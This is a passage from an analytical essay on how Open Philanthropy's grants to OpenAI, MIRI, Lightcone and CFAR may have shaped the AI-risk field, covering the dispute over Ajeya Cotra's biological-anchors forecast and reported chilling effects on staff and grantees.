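Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. On that timeline, MIRI's research looked useless, but OpenAI looked extremely important because Open Philanthropy expected a laboratory building advanced AI to have far more influence than organizations that worked only on the risks.

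Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other large sources of money. It noted that this was less true of its other grantees in the field. Its reluctance to dominate a grantee's budget therefore made it easier to give large sums to a well-funded organization than to a small one.

The grant involved close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI, were by then researchers at OpenAI. They also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The overlap shows how few people were advising on where the field's money should go. It isn't evidence that the advisers had been unfair to MIRI, since Christiano was the most optimistic of the four about its work.

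Of all Open Philanthropy's grants, this one looks most like an attempt to steer an organization. Open Philanthropy proposed the grant and a board seat together, to gain a say in a laboratory that could have managed without the grant. Resource dependence theory usually describes a weaker organization offering a board seat to a powerful one. Open Philanthropy did not mention a similar arrangement in its published reasons for funding MIRI, although it had more financial leverage there.

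The grant also shifted the field, as in the example of the ten research groups. MIRI could still argue that building advanced AI was too dangerous, but its funder gave far more money and respectability to people trying to build it.

### The dispute over biological anchors

Critics have also suggested that Open Philanthropy's money shifted the wider debate about AI toward the funder's own views. The best-known example of those views is a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher, that began circulating as a draft in September 2020.

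Cotra asked when someone would be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI. She estimated the amount needed from several biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computation a human brain does while growing up and the computation done by all of evolution. She then projected how fast computers would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve, and how much a rich developer would be willing to spend. She multiplied these together to get the effective computing power available each year, then estimated the chance that it would exceed the amount needed. Her median estimate was about 2050.

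The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose transformative AI needs 1,000 times as much effective computing power as anyone can afford now. The affordable amount will reach that level in 12 years if it grows tenfold every four years, or in six years if it grows tenfold every two.

Yudkowsky attacked the method in Cotra's report in a long LessWrong essay in December 2021, calling it a trick that never works. He argued that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about the amount one needs from the amount the other needs. He added that someone might discover a better way to build AI at any time, making the old estimate irrelevant, and that earlier forecasters had used such comparisons and been wrong. Karnofsky replied on LessWrong that he valued the report more for setting rough limits on when advanced AI might arrive than for pinpointing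 the date.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has donated to Lightcone, revisited the argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. He called the report "incredibly prescient" in many ways because it had correctly treated more computing power as the main route to better AI and had predicted the current boom.

Its date has held up less well, since Cotra brought her own middle estimate forward to about 2040 in 2022, and even that now looks late. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passed on a possible weakness that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had pointed out. Cotra had estimated that AI algorithms were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, using reference points such as how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these had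 little to do with AI algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, and Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

The objection supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of biological comparisons. But Cotra was right that existing methods would keep improving as developers spent more on computing, and that was more important for a funder.

The dispute is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy silenced other views. Yudkowsky attacked its most prominent forecast, Cotra's, on a website it had funded, while MIRI was still using its last Open Philanthropy grant. He risked less than this suggests, though, because MIRI had received the cryptocurrency gifts earlier that year. Open Philanthropy also did not ignore the possibility that AI would arrive before Cotra's date, since its largest bet, on OpenAI, made most sense if AI arrived early.

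Berger answered the charge of undue influence by saying that Open Philanthropy's grantees and staff "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about the risks from AI. He cited, among other examples, two studies by grantees. One found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while the other found that current models did not increase the risk.

A funder can fund real disagreement and still exclude some positions. Both of those studies start from the premise that the danger deserves research. A better test would compare the groups Open Philanthropy funded with those it turned down, but it doesn't publish a list of rejected applicants.

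### Choosing projects and steering people

Lightcone is the clearest example of funding changing what an organization worked on. Habryka stopped building Lightspeed Grants, his program for other donors, largely because Open Philanthropy had narrowed its support. He didn't come to agree with Open Philanthropy, and he later returned to the idea with Lightcone Commons.

However, the funding did not fully determine what Lightcone did. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants helped pay for Lightcone's shared offices in Berkeley, but Lightcone closed them a few months later. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace wrote on LessWrong in March 2023 that they made the decision partly because they had come to doubt whether the community using the offices was doing good.

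CFAR's case is less clear. In December 2016, a few months after its first Open Philanthropy grant, Anna Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on helping people think well for the sake of AI safety. Open Philanthropy valued the workshops for the same reason, but so did most of CFAR's other donors, and Salamon was worried about AI too. Open Philanthropy was therefore one of several influences favoring that focus.

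Open Philanthropy said it made these grants partly to steer people into certain careers. This could shape the field for longer than any single research grant, because people who change careers take their new interests to later employers. The effect is also hard to measure. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey covered people who had already made promising choices, and many of them might have made those choices without help.

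### Chilling effects

Habryka believed that Moskovitz's decisions had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff and on many of the people it funded. He thought fear of the consequences kept them from saying or doing things that nobody had forbidden.

In a later podcast interview, Habryka said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around the middle of 2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a good project's risk to the funder's reputation had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy sent the podcast's hosts a written response but didn't provide a guest.

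Berger had described part of this change in March 2024, three months before the withdrawal. He wrote that Cari Tuna and Moskovitz were more involved than before, and that the couple's views would now influence some decisions the staff would recently have made alone. He welcomed this and expected them to keep giving the staff "an appropriate — and very welcome — level of deference". His account supports Habryka's account of when the change happened, but does not support Habryka's claim that the staff and the funder talked too little.

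Moskovitz partly accepted the complaint. After Habryka described how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz replied that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Since he didn't work in the office, he trusted Habryka's impression of the staff more than his own. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over the disagreement, so many people at Open Philanthropy still agreed with Habryka and wanted to work with him.

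This exchange concerned employees, so it is only indirect evidence about grantees. An employee who expects Good Ventures to refuse an unusual project may discourage the applicant early, and other applicants who hear about it may not ask. Good Ventures made such guessing more likely by never publishing a list of the work it would no longer fund.

One participant in the forum discussion, who used the name "conflictaverse", passed on what former grantees had said about Open Philanthropy's staff but would not identify any sources, partly to stay anonymous. Someone afraid of a funder might do this, but it is also common on internet forums.

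The funder also spoke less openly. One reader who had once found Open Philanthropy very straightforward thought its public statements had become carefully worded to look good or be easy to defend. Moskovitz was also sharing fewer details to avoid attacks, so grantees knew even less about what the funder would accept.

There was still plenty of open criticism. In the same discussion, Habryka told Moskovitz that the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world". He had made similar criticisms on LessWrong. Lightcone's last grant had more than a year left, but by then Good Ventures had decided to withdraw, so he had less to lose.

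Another commenter, Jacob Eliosoff, replied to someone who had never seen anyone except Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Eliosoff said he had heard a lot of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise, and had put considerable energy into criticizing it himself. Both impressions could be accurate if people complained freely about the staff but were more careful about Moskovitz because the money was his, or if they saw the two as separate.

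LessWrong was probably harder to influence than an ordinary grantee. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the people who ran the site, but users wrote most of the posts for free. A user with an unrelated job could criticize the funder without risking their income, but a researcher paid by another Open Philanthropy grantee had more reason to be careful, even if the site's moderators would have welcomed the post.

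The public criticism shows that some people felt able to speak, but it is little help in estimating how many did not. Suppose ten groups each have an idea that the funder might dislike, and six drop it without asking. If the funder accepts the other four, its records will show a 100% approval rate. Confidential interviews with former grantees and staff could uncover some of the dropped ideas, though people may not remember a project they briefly considered years ago.

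Habryka's abandoned work on Lightspeed Grants is public knowledge because he complained about it. Someone who dropped a project to stay on good terms with a funder would have the same reason not to talk about it.
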